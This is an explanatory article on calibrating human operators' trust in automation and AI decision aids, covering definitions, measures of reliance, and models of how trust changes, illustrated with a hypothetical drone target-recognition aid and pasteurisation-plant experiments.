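# Trust calibration between human operators and autonomous systems: how feedback and training shape it

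## What does it mean for trust in a machine to be calibrated?

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with technical systems, have researched it since the 1980s, first among operators of industrial automation and more recently among people who use artificial intelligence (AI). An operator uses or supervises a system and can accept, check or override what it does. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions with little moment-to-moment human direction. "Automation" is the older and broader term.

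A hypothetical drone operator uses a target-recognition aid, a program that marks objects in the video feed and labels them as tanks, trucks or something else. The aid is right 95% of the time by day and 60% at night, so no single level of trust suits both conditions. Gaps of this size occur in real systems. Project Maven, a US military AI programme, identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow, against 84% for soldiers, according to Bloomberg figures from 2024 that the Kyiv Independent reported.

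### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which describes it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. There would be no uncertainty if the drone operator could send someone to look at every vehicle, and no vulnerability if the video came from a simulator and nobody stood to lose anything. Trust matters when the operator has to act on a label without time to check it, and someone will be harmed if the label is wrong.

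Reliance is the behaviour of depending on the system, which here means acting on the label without examining the raw image. Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator believes, from watching the aid, that it labelled nineteen of the last twenty vehicles correctly. The resulting sense that the aid will serve the mission is an attitude, and this attitude is trust. The operator then intends to accept the next label and presses the key to do so, which is reliance.

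Operators' trust in a machine does not always determine whether they rely on it. An operator watching four feeds at night, with ten seconds for each decision, may accept a label without trusting it at all. Another may trust the aid completely by day but ignore it because switching it on takes longer than looking. Workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own skill all affect reliance, so keypress records are an unreliable measure of trust.

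Researchers disagree about whether to separate trust from intention and behaviour. In a much-cited 1995 definition, Mayer and colleagues treated trust as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and other writers have equated it with the behaviour itself. Lee and See objected that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour. Their objection seems right, but researchers have had trouble maintaining the distinction in practice. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that studies treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas and then measure them in much the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the machine's advice. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*,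 also found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust.

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. The drone operator who accepts night-time labels unchecked is misusing the aid, and one who switches it off at noon is disusing it. Switching it off at midnight may be neither, if the operator is more than 60% accurate without it. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. A commander who assigns the aid to night missions because it did well in daylight would be an example. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the operator is not always the source of the problem.

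### Calibration as a line on a diagram

Lee and See illustrated calibration with a diagram that plots the operator's trust in the automation (vertical axis) against the automation's capability (horizontal axis). Trust matches capability along a diagonal line that rises from the corner where both are low. Points above the line represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, which may lead to misuse. Points below it represent undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust), which may lead to disuse.

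Low trust in a poor machine is as well calibrated as high trust in an excellent one, so calibration has no preferred level of trust. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, developed a guide to interpreting scores on a trust questionnaire. In the guide, moderate-to-high trust is the desirable range, and "I trust it completely" is a possible sign of overtrust. That warning is sensible for most technology, but a machine that never failed would deserve complete trust and a useless one would deserve none. A fixed range therefore cannot replace comparing trust with how trustworthy the particular system is, and Beltrão and colleagues themselves insist on interpreting the scores in context.

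We can plot the drone operator's trust on the diagram if we define it as the share of labels the operator expects to be right. This is a simplification, because trust is an attitude and more than a forecast, but it lets us express trust as a number. A well-calibrated operator expects 95% of the labels to be right by day and 60% at night, and both points lie on the diagonal.

Now suppose that the aid labels 100 vehicles by day and 100 at night. It gets 95 right by day and 60 at night, for a total of 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. A second operator trusts it at 77.5% both by day and at night. This operator would predict the total correctly, but their trust is 17.5 points too low by day and 17.5 points too high at night. On the diagram, this trust is a flat line that crosses the diagonal at a capability of 77.5%, whereas the aid's capability is always either 95% or 60%.

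The effect of this flat trust depends on the operator's own skill. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in doing the job by hand. Suppose the second operator can identify 80% of vehicles by eye, day or night, and knows it. Since 80 is more than 77.5, this operator always overrules the aid and gets 160 vehicles right. With calibrated trust, the same operator would use the aid by day and their own eyes at night, and would get 175 right, so the flat trust has led to disuse of the aid by day. If the operator's own accuracy is 70%, the same flat trust leads to misuse at night, because the operator always follows the aid and gets 155 right, where calibrated trust would have given 165.

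The example so far has equal numbers of day and night labels, which understates how misleading the average can be. If only one label in ten comes from a night flight, the aid's overall accuracy is 91.5%. An operator who trusts it at that level has 3.5 points too little trust by day and 31.5 points too much at night. The rarer the bad conditions are, the higher the overall accuracy and the larger the overtrust when they occur. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the safety of high-stakes systems whose outputs come with explanations depends on whether users recognise when the system is more or less reliable and adapt to it, which raising or lowering average trust does not achieve.

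Some researchers have turned the diagram into a formula. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, put an estimate of human trust, H, and an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, M, on the same scale from 0 to 1 and take the difference:

gap = H − M

If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, the user overtrusts the system; if it is below minus the tolerance, the user undertrusts it; anything in between counts as calibrated. For the operator with flat trust, the gap is −0.175 by day and +0.175 at night. With a tolerance of 0.1, this operator undertrusts the system by day and overtrusts it at night, but with a tolerance of 0.2 the operator counts as calibrated at both times. Ding and colleagues recommend a smaller tolerance where more is at stake. Calibration is hard to measure because the formula also needs values for H and M, neither of which anyone can observe directly.

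### Resolution and specificity

Lee and See added two more properties of trust because the distance from the diagonal does not show what kind of mistake an operator is making.

Resolution, a term from 1998 work by Cohen and colleagues, is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. It is poor when a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust. An operator who trusts the aid at 77.5% at all hours has no resolution. One who trusts it at 80% by day and 75% at night has a little, because trust falls by 5 points when the aid's accuracy falls by 35. Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration, though. An operator who trusts the aid at 75% by day and 40% at night matches the full 35-point drop but is still 20 points too low both times. This operator has to learn that the aid is better than it seems, while the other two have to learn that its accuracy differs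 between day and night.

Specificity is the degree to which an operator's trust attaches to a particular part or state of the system instead of to the system as a whole. Functional specificity, one of its two forms, concerns the parts. Suppose the drone's software also keeps the camera locked on a moving vehicle, and does this as well in the dark as in daylight. An operator with high functional specificity continues to trust the tracking at night while checking every label. An operator with low functional specificity judges the software as a whole, so they may stop using tracking that works after a run of wrong labels, or trust the labels too much because the tracking is smooth.

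Temporal specificity is high when trust follows momentary changes in the system's capability, and low when trust reflects only the long-run record. An operator may know that the aid is poor at night and still trust it as much as in daytime for the first hour after sunset, or in a bank of fog at noon. Lee and See include under this heading both the adjustment people make after a failure and the adjustment they ought to make when circumstances change, before anything has gone wrong. The second adjustment matters because the first mistake may not come early. If the aid is 60% accurate at night and its errors are independent of one another, an operator who waits for a mistake before becoming careful will get three correct labels first on about 22% of nights (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

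These ideas are also applied outside control rooms. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) uses calibration, resolution and specificity to discuss programs that help people write code.

Calibrating trust to capability assumes there is some way to establish how often the system is right. Benk and Sokol argue that many of the decisions to which researchers now apply the idea offer no such standard. The drone's labels do, because someone can check whether a vehicle is a tank, and the figures of 95% and 60% depend on such checks. But whether to fire on the vehicle depends on aims, alternatives and consequences that may be unknown or in dispute, so a program that recommended strikes would have no comparable accuracy figure for the operator's trust to match.

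### Where the idea came from

Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might govern people's dealings with automation as it does their dealings with each other. The idea of calibrating that trust goes back to Muir, who in 1987 published a model of trust between people and machines with decision aids in mind. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*, summarises Muir's four recommendations, which apply easily to the drone. The first is to train operators in how the aid works and to design it so that its decisions are easy to interpret. The second is to make the limits of its performance clear, so that operators have realistic expectations. The third is to leave operators the authority to decide which tasks the aid gets. The fourth is to find the mistaken belief responsible when trust is poorly calibrated, and correct it in training.

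Lee and Moray then added self-confidence in 1992, and in 1994 they described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capability. Parasuraman and Riley named the behaviours that can follow when the two do not correspond. Lee and See's 2004 review combined this work with research on trust between people. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe the review as the most cited work on the subject. They also note that its theory was meant for machines of limited intelligence, such as robotic arms on an assembly line, and they extend it to systems that act as assistants or co-workers. In their extension, calibration still means the accuracy of a judgement of trust.

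How operators form that judgement in the first place is a question for psychology. The practical question is what information would correct it, and the drone operator could get such information at several points:

- Before the first mission, trainers can warn the operator that the aid does badly at night, or let the operator work with it in simulated darkness and run into the failures.
- Live feedback comes during the work, for example as a confidence figure beside each label or a notice that the light is now too poor for the aid.
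- Outcome feedback comes after a decision, when the operator learns whether the vehicle really was a tank, and so whether the aid and the operator were right.
- In a review afterwards, the operator goes back over the whole mission and compares the moments of reliance with the moments when the aid deserved it.

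## How can trust calibration be measured?

Calibration compares an operator's trust with a system's capability. Capability is easier to measure in a laboratory, because the experimenter decides how often the aid will be right. Trust is harder to measure because it shows only in its effects on behaviour, such as reliance, as Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles*. Researchers can ask operators how much they trust a system or observe how they use it, but the two methods do not always give the same result.

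### Asking operators

The best-known trust questionnaire comes from a project for the US Air Force. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) grouped words that people link with trust in machines and wrote 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually cite the version published in a journal in 2000.

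Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, which would let a researcher reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all 12 answers into a single score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested this view with 1,485 people, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than one. A single average loses information because an operator who agrees strongly with both sets of statements gets the same middling score as one who has no opinion.

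The scale may also inflate scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues looked for this in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* and found a skew toward positive ratings. The skew does little harm when a researcher compares two groups who fill in the same form, but it is a more serious problem for measuring calibration, because an operator with the right amount of trust may appear to have too much.

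Even a flawless questionnaire could not show whether 5.5 out of 7 is too much trust in an aid that is right 80% of the time. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 studies, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) conclude that trust and capability lie on different scales and cannot be compared directly. Researchers can instead ask people to forecast the system's performance, as in the drone example, and subtract the true number from the forecast, though a forecast captures only part of trust. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) applies the same subtraction to participants' estimates of how many decisions they themselves got right.

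Operators cannot fill in a 12-item form every few minutes, so studies that follow trust over time often use single questions. These interrupt the work less, but Wischnewski and colleagues consider them less reliable. Frequent measurement can also alter the trust it is supposed to measure. When Ding and colleagues tested their gap formula on 15 participants, the screen showed the program's running estimate of each person's trust, with a warning if it was too high or too low. Seeing such a warning may well change how much a person trusts the system.

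Asking people whether their own trust is well calibrated does not show whether it is. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their chosen system more also rated their trust as better calibrated. Someone who badly overtrusts a system could give the same answers. Rehman acknowledges that the survey measured only perceived calibration, because it did not record how well the systems performed.

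### Counting accepted advice

Behaviour is easier to compare with an aid's performance, because researchers can measure both by counting cases. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that the operator follows. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80. Operators A and B each accept 80 recommendations. When they reject advice, they choose the opposite answer, so rejecting wrong advice leads to a correct decision.

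| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Operator B | 78 | 2 | 80% | 96 |
| Someone who always accepts | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

A accepts 80% of the aid's right advice and 80% of its wrong advice, about as if A rejected every fifth recommendation regardless of the case. A therefore does worse than someone who accepts everything without reading it. Measured by acceptance rate, however, A and B are both perfectly calibrated, since each follows 80% of the advice and the aid is right 80% of the time.

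*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example. If an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow 66.7% of its recommendations, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. For the aid in the table, 80 acceptances can result in anywhere from 60 to 100 correct decisions. The range is widest when the acceptance rate equals the aid's accuracy, which is when calibration looks perfect.

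Separate counts for right and wrong advice remove this ambiguity. From the definitions in Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, it follows that

correct decisions = right recommendations + wrong ones rejected − right ones rejected

For A this gives 80 + 4 − 16 = 68, and for B it gives 80 + 18 − 2 = 96. An operator improves on the aid only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than right ones.

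Counting responses to right and wrong advice separately can change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), but mostly because it was more willing to accept advice. It followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%, a drop that may be due to chance). Across the whole experiment, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they finished about 11 points below the 75% they would have scored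 by accepting everything.

The two rates describe A's failure but do not explain it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates the loss caused by relying too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. Which loss A suffers depends on whether the cases contain clues to the aid's mistakes. If a careful reader could spot every mistake, A accepts the right number of recommendations but chooses them badly, loses 32 correct decisions, and needs to learn what the mistakes look like. If the cases contain no clues, the best policy is to accept every recommendation, and A loses 12 correct decisions by rejecting some.

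### Recording what the operator thought first

B may not have used the aid at all. A person who ignored it and got 96 of the 100 cases right alone could produce the same row in the table, with 78 cases where both the person and the aid were right and 2 where both were wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreement is not evidence of reliance when the person already held the same view. Many researchers therefore ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and then let them revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

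With first answers on record, a researcher can calculate the switch fraction: how often people who disagree with the aid go over to its answer. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice, which measures how far people move. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists both as descriptions of how people rely on AI, and distinguishes them from measures of whether they rely on it appropriately. For that purpose Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a pair of rates:

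- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm.

If B ignores the aid, relative AI reliance is 0% and relative self-reliance is 100%. A B who needs the aid might start with correct answers in 60 of the 80 cases where the aid is right and 18 of the 20 where it is wrong. With the aid's help, B then corrects 18 of the 20 mistakes made where the aid is right, and keeps all 18 correct answers where it is wrong. Relative AI reliance is 90%, relative self-reliance is still 100%, and the final score is again 96.

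Schoeffer and colleagues note two drawbacks of the method: in many real jobs nobody decides independently before the advice arrives, and people may stick to a first answer once they have given it. For data without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a control group that did not. This gives an average for each case but cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

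### When reported trust and behaviour diverge

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tracked trust ratings and answer switching while an aid's reliability changed. They recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, excluding those whose own answers were little better than guesses. Participants looked at images made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and said which colour was more common. They then saw the aid's answer and could switch before giving their final one. They completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50. For half of the participants, the aid's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points per block, from 50% (chance) to 100%. For the other half, it fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps. Every ten trials, participants marked on a sliding scale how far they agreed with the statement "I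 can trust the automated detection system".

Reported trust did not follow changes in the aid's performance. The analysis found no reliable difference in trust between the groups, no change over the blocks and no sign that the groups diverged (p = 0.74). Dependence, which Holland and colleagues defined as the switch fraction, tended to rise by about 2 points per block in the group whose aid improved and to fall by about 3 points per block in the other group. Both trends were slight and neither was significant alone, but the difference between them was significant (p < 0.001).

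The ratings alone would suggest that these people could not tell a useless aid from a perfect one, but their switches suggest that they could, at least a little. The ratings also vary between studies. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, with the same changes in reliability but no first answers, trust ratings fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

Participants may have switched answers more often when the aid was more reliable without noticing any change in the aid. A participant whose first answers are 70% right will be wrong in 30% of disagreements with an aid that is 50% reliable, and in all disagreements with one that is 100% reliable. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers and give them up more easily, the switch fraction will rise with the aid's reliability even if their opinion of the aid stays the same. Separate switch rates for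 right and wrong advice could have tested this, but Holland and colleagues counted switches regardless of whether the answers were correct.

Such discrepancies have led some researchers to collect several measures at once. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of AI systems that display their reasoning, records whether people spot an error in the reasoning, whether they agree with the verdict, and how much they say they trust the system.

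### Comparing checks with what the situation requires

An acceptance rate does not show whether operators examined the evidence before accepting a recommendation. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) lists verification, intervention and delegation among the behaviours that researchers use to measure trust. But the number of checks an operator makes reveals little about calibration until someone works out how many the situation calls for.

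Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals an error, while acting on wrong advice leads to ten minutes of repairs. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, skipping a check leads to an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes of repairs, so the operator should check every recommendation. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the average is half a minute, which is less than a check takes. If a mistake takes 100 minutes to repair, checking the better aid saves time again. An operator who never checks may therefore be complacent, meaning that they check less than the aid's reliability and the stakes warrant, or may be acting sensibly. Even sensible operators miss some errors, so a missed failure does not by itself prove overtrust. Training experiments in Berlin scored operators on this principle by comparing the information they looked up with the information they needed to verify the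 aid's diagnosis.

The same reasoning works for delegation. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, either by hand or by passing images to an aid, and earned credit for speed and accuracy. The aid's reliability and the rules for credit determined an ideal number of images to pass on, so delegating 18 would count as overtrust and delegating only 10 as undertrust. This measure shows both the direction and the size of the error. But it still measures reliance rather than trust, and Wischnewski and colleagues caution that participants may delegate more just to save work.

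### Comparing one study with another

A survey of 96 studies by Wischnewski and colleagues, published at the 2023 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, found little uniformity in how researchers measure trust. Sixteen studies used the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, while others used one of about a dozen alternatives or a single question of their own. Many recorded behaviour, and a few measured brain activity or eye movements.

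The studies also use different criteria for calibration. Most treated higher average trust in a more reliable system than in a less reliable one as a sign of calibration. Some correlated trust with reliability, and others measured how far behaviour departed from an ideal. People who expect a 90% reliable aid to be right 95% of the time, and a 60% reliable aid to be right 85% of the time, would pass both the comparison and the correlation test because they trust the better aid more. Yet they would overtrust the weaker aid by 25 percentage points. Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid relative comparisons in particular, because these cannot reveal overtrust or undertrust.

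More recent work has not settled on a standard measure. Ventura and colleagues observe that many studies still rely on one overall trust rating. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, all of which measured behaviour. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 8 the acceptance rate. Two studies may therefore disagree about whether an intervention calibrates trust only because they measured different things.

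Final accuracy can be hard to compare across studies because it depends on how good the aid was. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the fuller display raised accuracy by 5 percentage points with an AI that was right 75% of the time. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, the fuller display would have lowered accuracy slightly, from 53.4% to 52.2%. This calculation requires both acceptance rates, so readers can't do it for a study that reports only final accuracy.

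## How do operators come to trust or distrust an autonomous system?

Before the first mission, the drone operator has seen none of the aid's labels but already trusts it to some degree. The manual explains what the aid is for, a trainer has described how it recognises vehicles, and colleagues have passed on their opinions. Experience then raises or lowers this initial trust, but does not always bring it closer to the aid's real accuracy, partly because operators learn little about an aid they have switched off.

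### What trust rests on

Lee and Moray (1992) identified performance, process and purpose as the bases of trust in automation. Performance is what the system does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. A drone operator may trust a vehicle-recognition aid because it labelled nineteen of the last twenty vehicles correctly, because its way of comparing outlines seems sound, or because engineers designed it for the kind of mission being flown.

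Lee and See relate these bases to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another. The parallel is weakest for purpose because a machine has no intentions, so an operator who trusts its purpose is trusting its designers.

People also use one basis of trust to make inferences about another. An operator who knows that the aid learned from daylight pictures can expect poor labels at night before seeing any. According to Lee and See, trust can be volatile when it rests on only one basis and tends to be stable when it rests on several. An operator who knows only the aid's score, for example, cannot tell whether a run of errors comes from passing fog or a damaged camera.

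Muir expected trust in machines to grow as it does between people, from predictability through dependability to faith. Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), found the opposite order, with faith mattering first. Lee and See attribute this to participants having read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it perform. Later attempts to repeat the experiment instead found that dependability best predicted trust from the start.

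A 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues pooled studies of trust in robots to compare the factors behind it. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives the correlations:

| Factor | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
| Robot's other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
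| Person's ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Person's characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

Performance has the strongest link, but a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in trust (0.6 squared).

In *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) found that understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of trust, whereas laboratory studies had pointed to reliability and competence. They observed experienced signallers at four UK signalling centres for 90 minutes each, and compared the time spent on monitoring, intervening and other activities with answers to a trust questionnaire. The signallers supervised a program that sets routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. It gives no notice of the route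 it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate it from experience. They rarely switch it off, but they often step in to force or block a particular decision.

These results are compatible because a correlation depends on how much a factor varies. Experimenters can vary a robot's reliability widely, whereas a railway needs automation that rarely fails. Two signallers may therefore work with equally reliable equipment but differ in how well they can predict what it will do. However, the study could not show that understanding produces trust, because people who already trust a system may also feel that they understand it.

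### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Lee and See describe three ways people turn information into trust. One is analysis, where the operator weighs the evidence, for instance by estimating how often the system's labels are right and the consequences of a wrong one. This takes time and attention, and experts seldom make such calculations consciously.

Judging a system by analogy takes less effort than evaluating it directly. The operator places the system in a category, such as certified equipment, and trusts it as much as other members of that category. Reputation can similarly affect trust. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowdown.

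Operators respond emotionally when a machine meets or violates their expectations. Lee and See argue that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task. Before healthy participants consciously recognised which choices were risky, they sweated slightly ahead of those choices and began to avoid them. The task involved no machine, so it supports the argument only indirectly. Zuboff, a researcher who studied the computerisation of factories, spoke to a boiler operator whose experience is more relevant. The operator had judged the boiler by its sounds and smells and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable when computerised control took these cues away.

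### The pasteurisation plant experiments

Many of the early findings about trust in machines come from a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant, which heats liquid to kill germs. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, each participant ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40.

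Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and See add that a fault's largest effect on trust was immediate, and a smaller effect lingered over later trials. After a brief fault, trust recovered gradually but not completely. When a fault persisted, trust fell until operators understood it and learned to work around it.

In two experiments by Muir and Moray with a simulated process of the same kind, operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. This reaction may be reasonable, since a harmless fault can warn of a harmful one. But if operators lose trust after every small fault regardless of its consequences, they may end up rejecting a machine that does its job.

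Trust depended on how predictable a fault was as well as on its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can correct for a constant error. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, setting it about 9% lower gives the right flow, but no setting corrects a pump that sometimes delivers 3% too much and sometimes 3% too little. Riley found in 1994 that people also rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

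In simulated plant experiments by Lee and Moray and by Muir and Moray, a fault in one automatic controller did not change trust in other, independent controllers. Operators' trust was therefore somewhat specific to each controller's function, although the simulation made this easy by giving each controller a separate job.

### Self-confidence and manual control

A drop in trust does not by itself lead an operator to take over. Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment supported their proposal that self-confidence also matters. Operators tended to control the plant by hand when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, and to leave the plant to the automation when their trust was higher. Balfe and colleagues note in their review of this research that participants sometimes kept using automation through a fault because they could not manage the plant manually.

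The same comparison helps explain behaviour outside the plant. Kantowitz and colleagues found that errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers in the familiar city had more confidence in finding their own way, though the aid was no worse there. Riley found that students were more self-confident than airline pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation, perhaps because the pilots were used to automation.

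An operator can misuse or disuse a machine because they misjudge their own ability. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, the automation copied each person's earlier behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. Participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. Their mistake could equally have been about their own ability, so better information about the automation might not have helped.

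### How trust and use reinforce each other

Trust affects how much operators use and check a system, and this in turn affects what they learn about it. Distrust can become self-sustaining in the following way:

1. A fault lowers the operator's trust in an automatic pump below their confidence in manual control.
2. The operator switches to manual control.
3. Engineers repair the pump controller, but since it is off, the operator sees no sign of the improvement.
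4. Trust stays low, and the operator continues to work by hand.

Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment. The effect depends on the type of system. Operators can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump. The drone aid puts labels on the screen whether or not the operator acts on them, so a distrustful operator can still notice that they have become more accurate.

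High trust can also sustain itself. An operator who trusts a system checks it less and so misses some of its faults. The system then seems more reliable than it is, so the operator trusts it more and checks it even less. Experiments on monitoring are consistent with this account but do not prove it. People who only had to watch the automation detected almost all of its failures, but in experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who also had other tasks missed many more. Experienced pilots did the same. Lee and See point to another possible explanation, that busy operators sensibly spend less time checking a machine that seldom fails.

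Briefly returning a task to the operator can improve how well they later monitor the automation. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who took over engine monitoring for 10 minutes were much better at detecting failures after the automation resumed the task.

People who tend to trust machines are not necessarily poor monitors. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's "complacency potential" with a questionnaire and expected high scorers to miss more failures. When the automation's reliability was constant, however, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, and research on trust between people offers some support for this.

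Because of these loops, a small initial difference in trust can grow. If one operator trusts a controller slightly more than their own skill and another slightly less, the first will switch it on and see it succeed, while the second will leave it off and not see how it performs. Lee and See propose this as a reason for the large differences they found between individuals.

First impressions may last for the same reason. Fox and Boehm-Davis found that trust in a system that started out unreliable stayed lower even after the system improved, but trust was more resilient when reliability started high and then declined. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human AI interactions*, from Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary overreliance or underreliance. Participants also became more tolerant of an AI system's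 errors as they grew familiar with it, which was not always appropriate.

Operators' expectations affect their trust in a system before they first use it. People often underestimate imperfect automation, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests that this may be because they expect it to be flawless. Someone who expects no mistakes learns more from the first one than someone who expects a few. There is no agreed level of reliability below which trust collapses; Lee and See cite estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% from different systems.

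### Mathematical models of trust over time

Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of previous trust, the plant's output and any fault. In simplified form:

T(t) = c + φT(t − 1) + pP(t) − fF(t)

Here T is trust, P is performance, and F is 1 if a fault occurs and 0 if not. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the ratings. The most important is φ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of a change in trust carries over to the next trial. The model is first-order, meaning that it uses values from no further back than the previous trial.

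Suppose a fault lowers trust by 20 points and φ is 0.8. If the plant then runs normally, 16 points of the drop remain after one more trial, 6.6 after five and 2.1 after ten. With a φ of 0.95, 12 points would remain after ten trials. Lee and See equate the speed of this decay with temporal specificity, because trust that changes slowly cannot follow a system whose capability changes quickly. They report that the equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance in the 1994 experiment.

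Guo and Yang's 2020 model treats trust as an estimate based on accumulated evidence. As Yang and colleagues explain, it builds on three findings. Trust depends on its previous level, failures affect it more than successes do, and it settles down as people gain experience with the same machine. The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The average of the distribution is

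trust = a / (a + b)

where a is the weight of favourable evidence and b the weight of unfavourable evidence. Each success adds to a, and each failure adds a larger amount to b.

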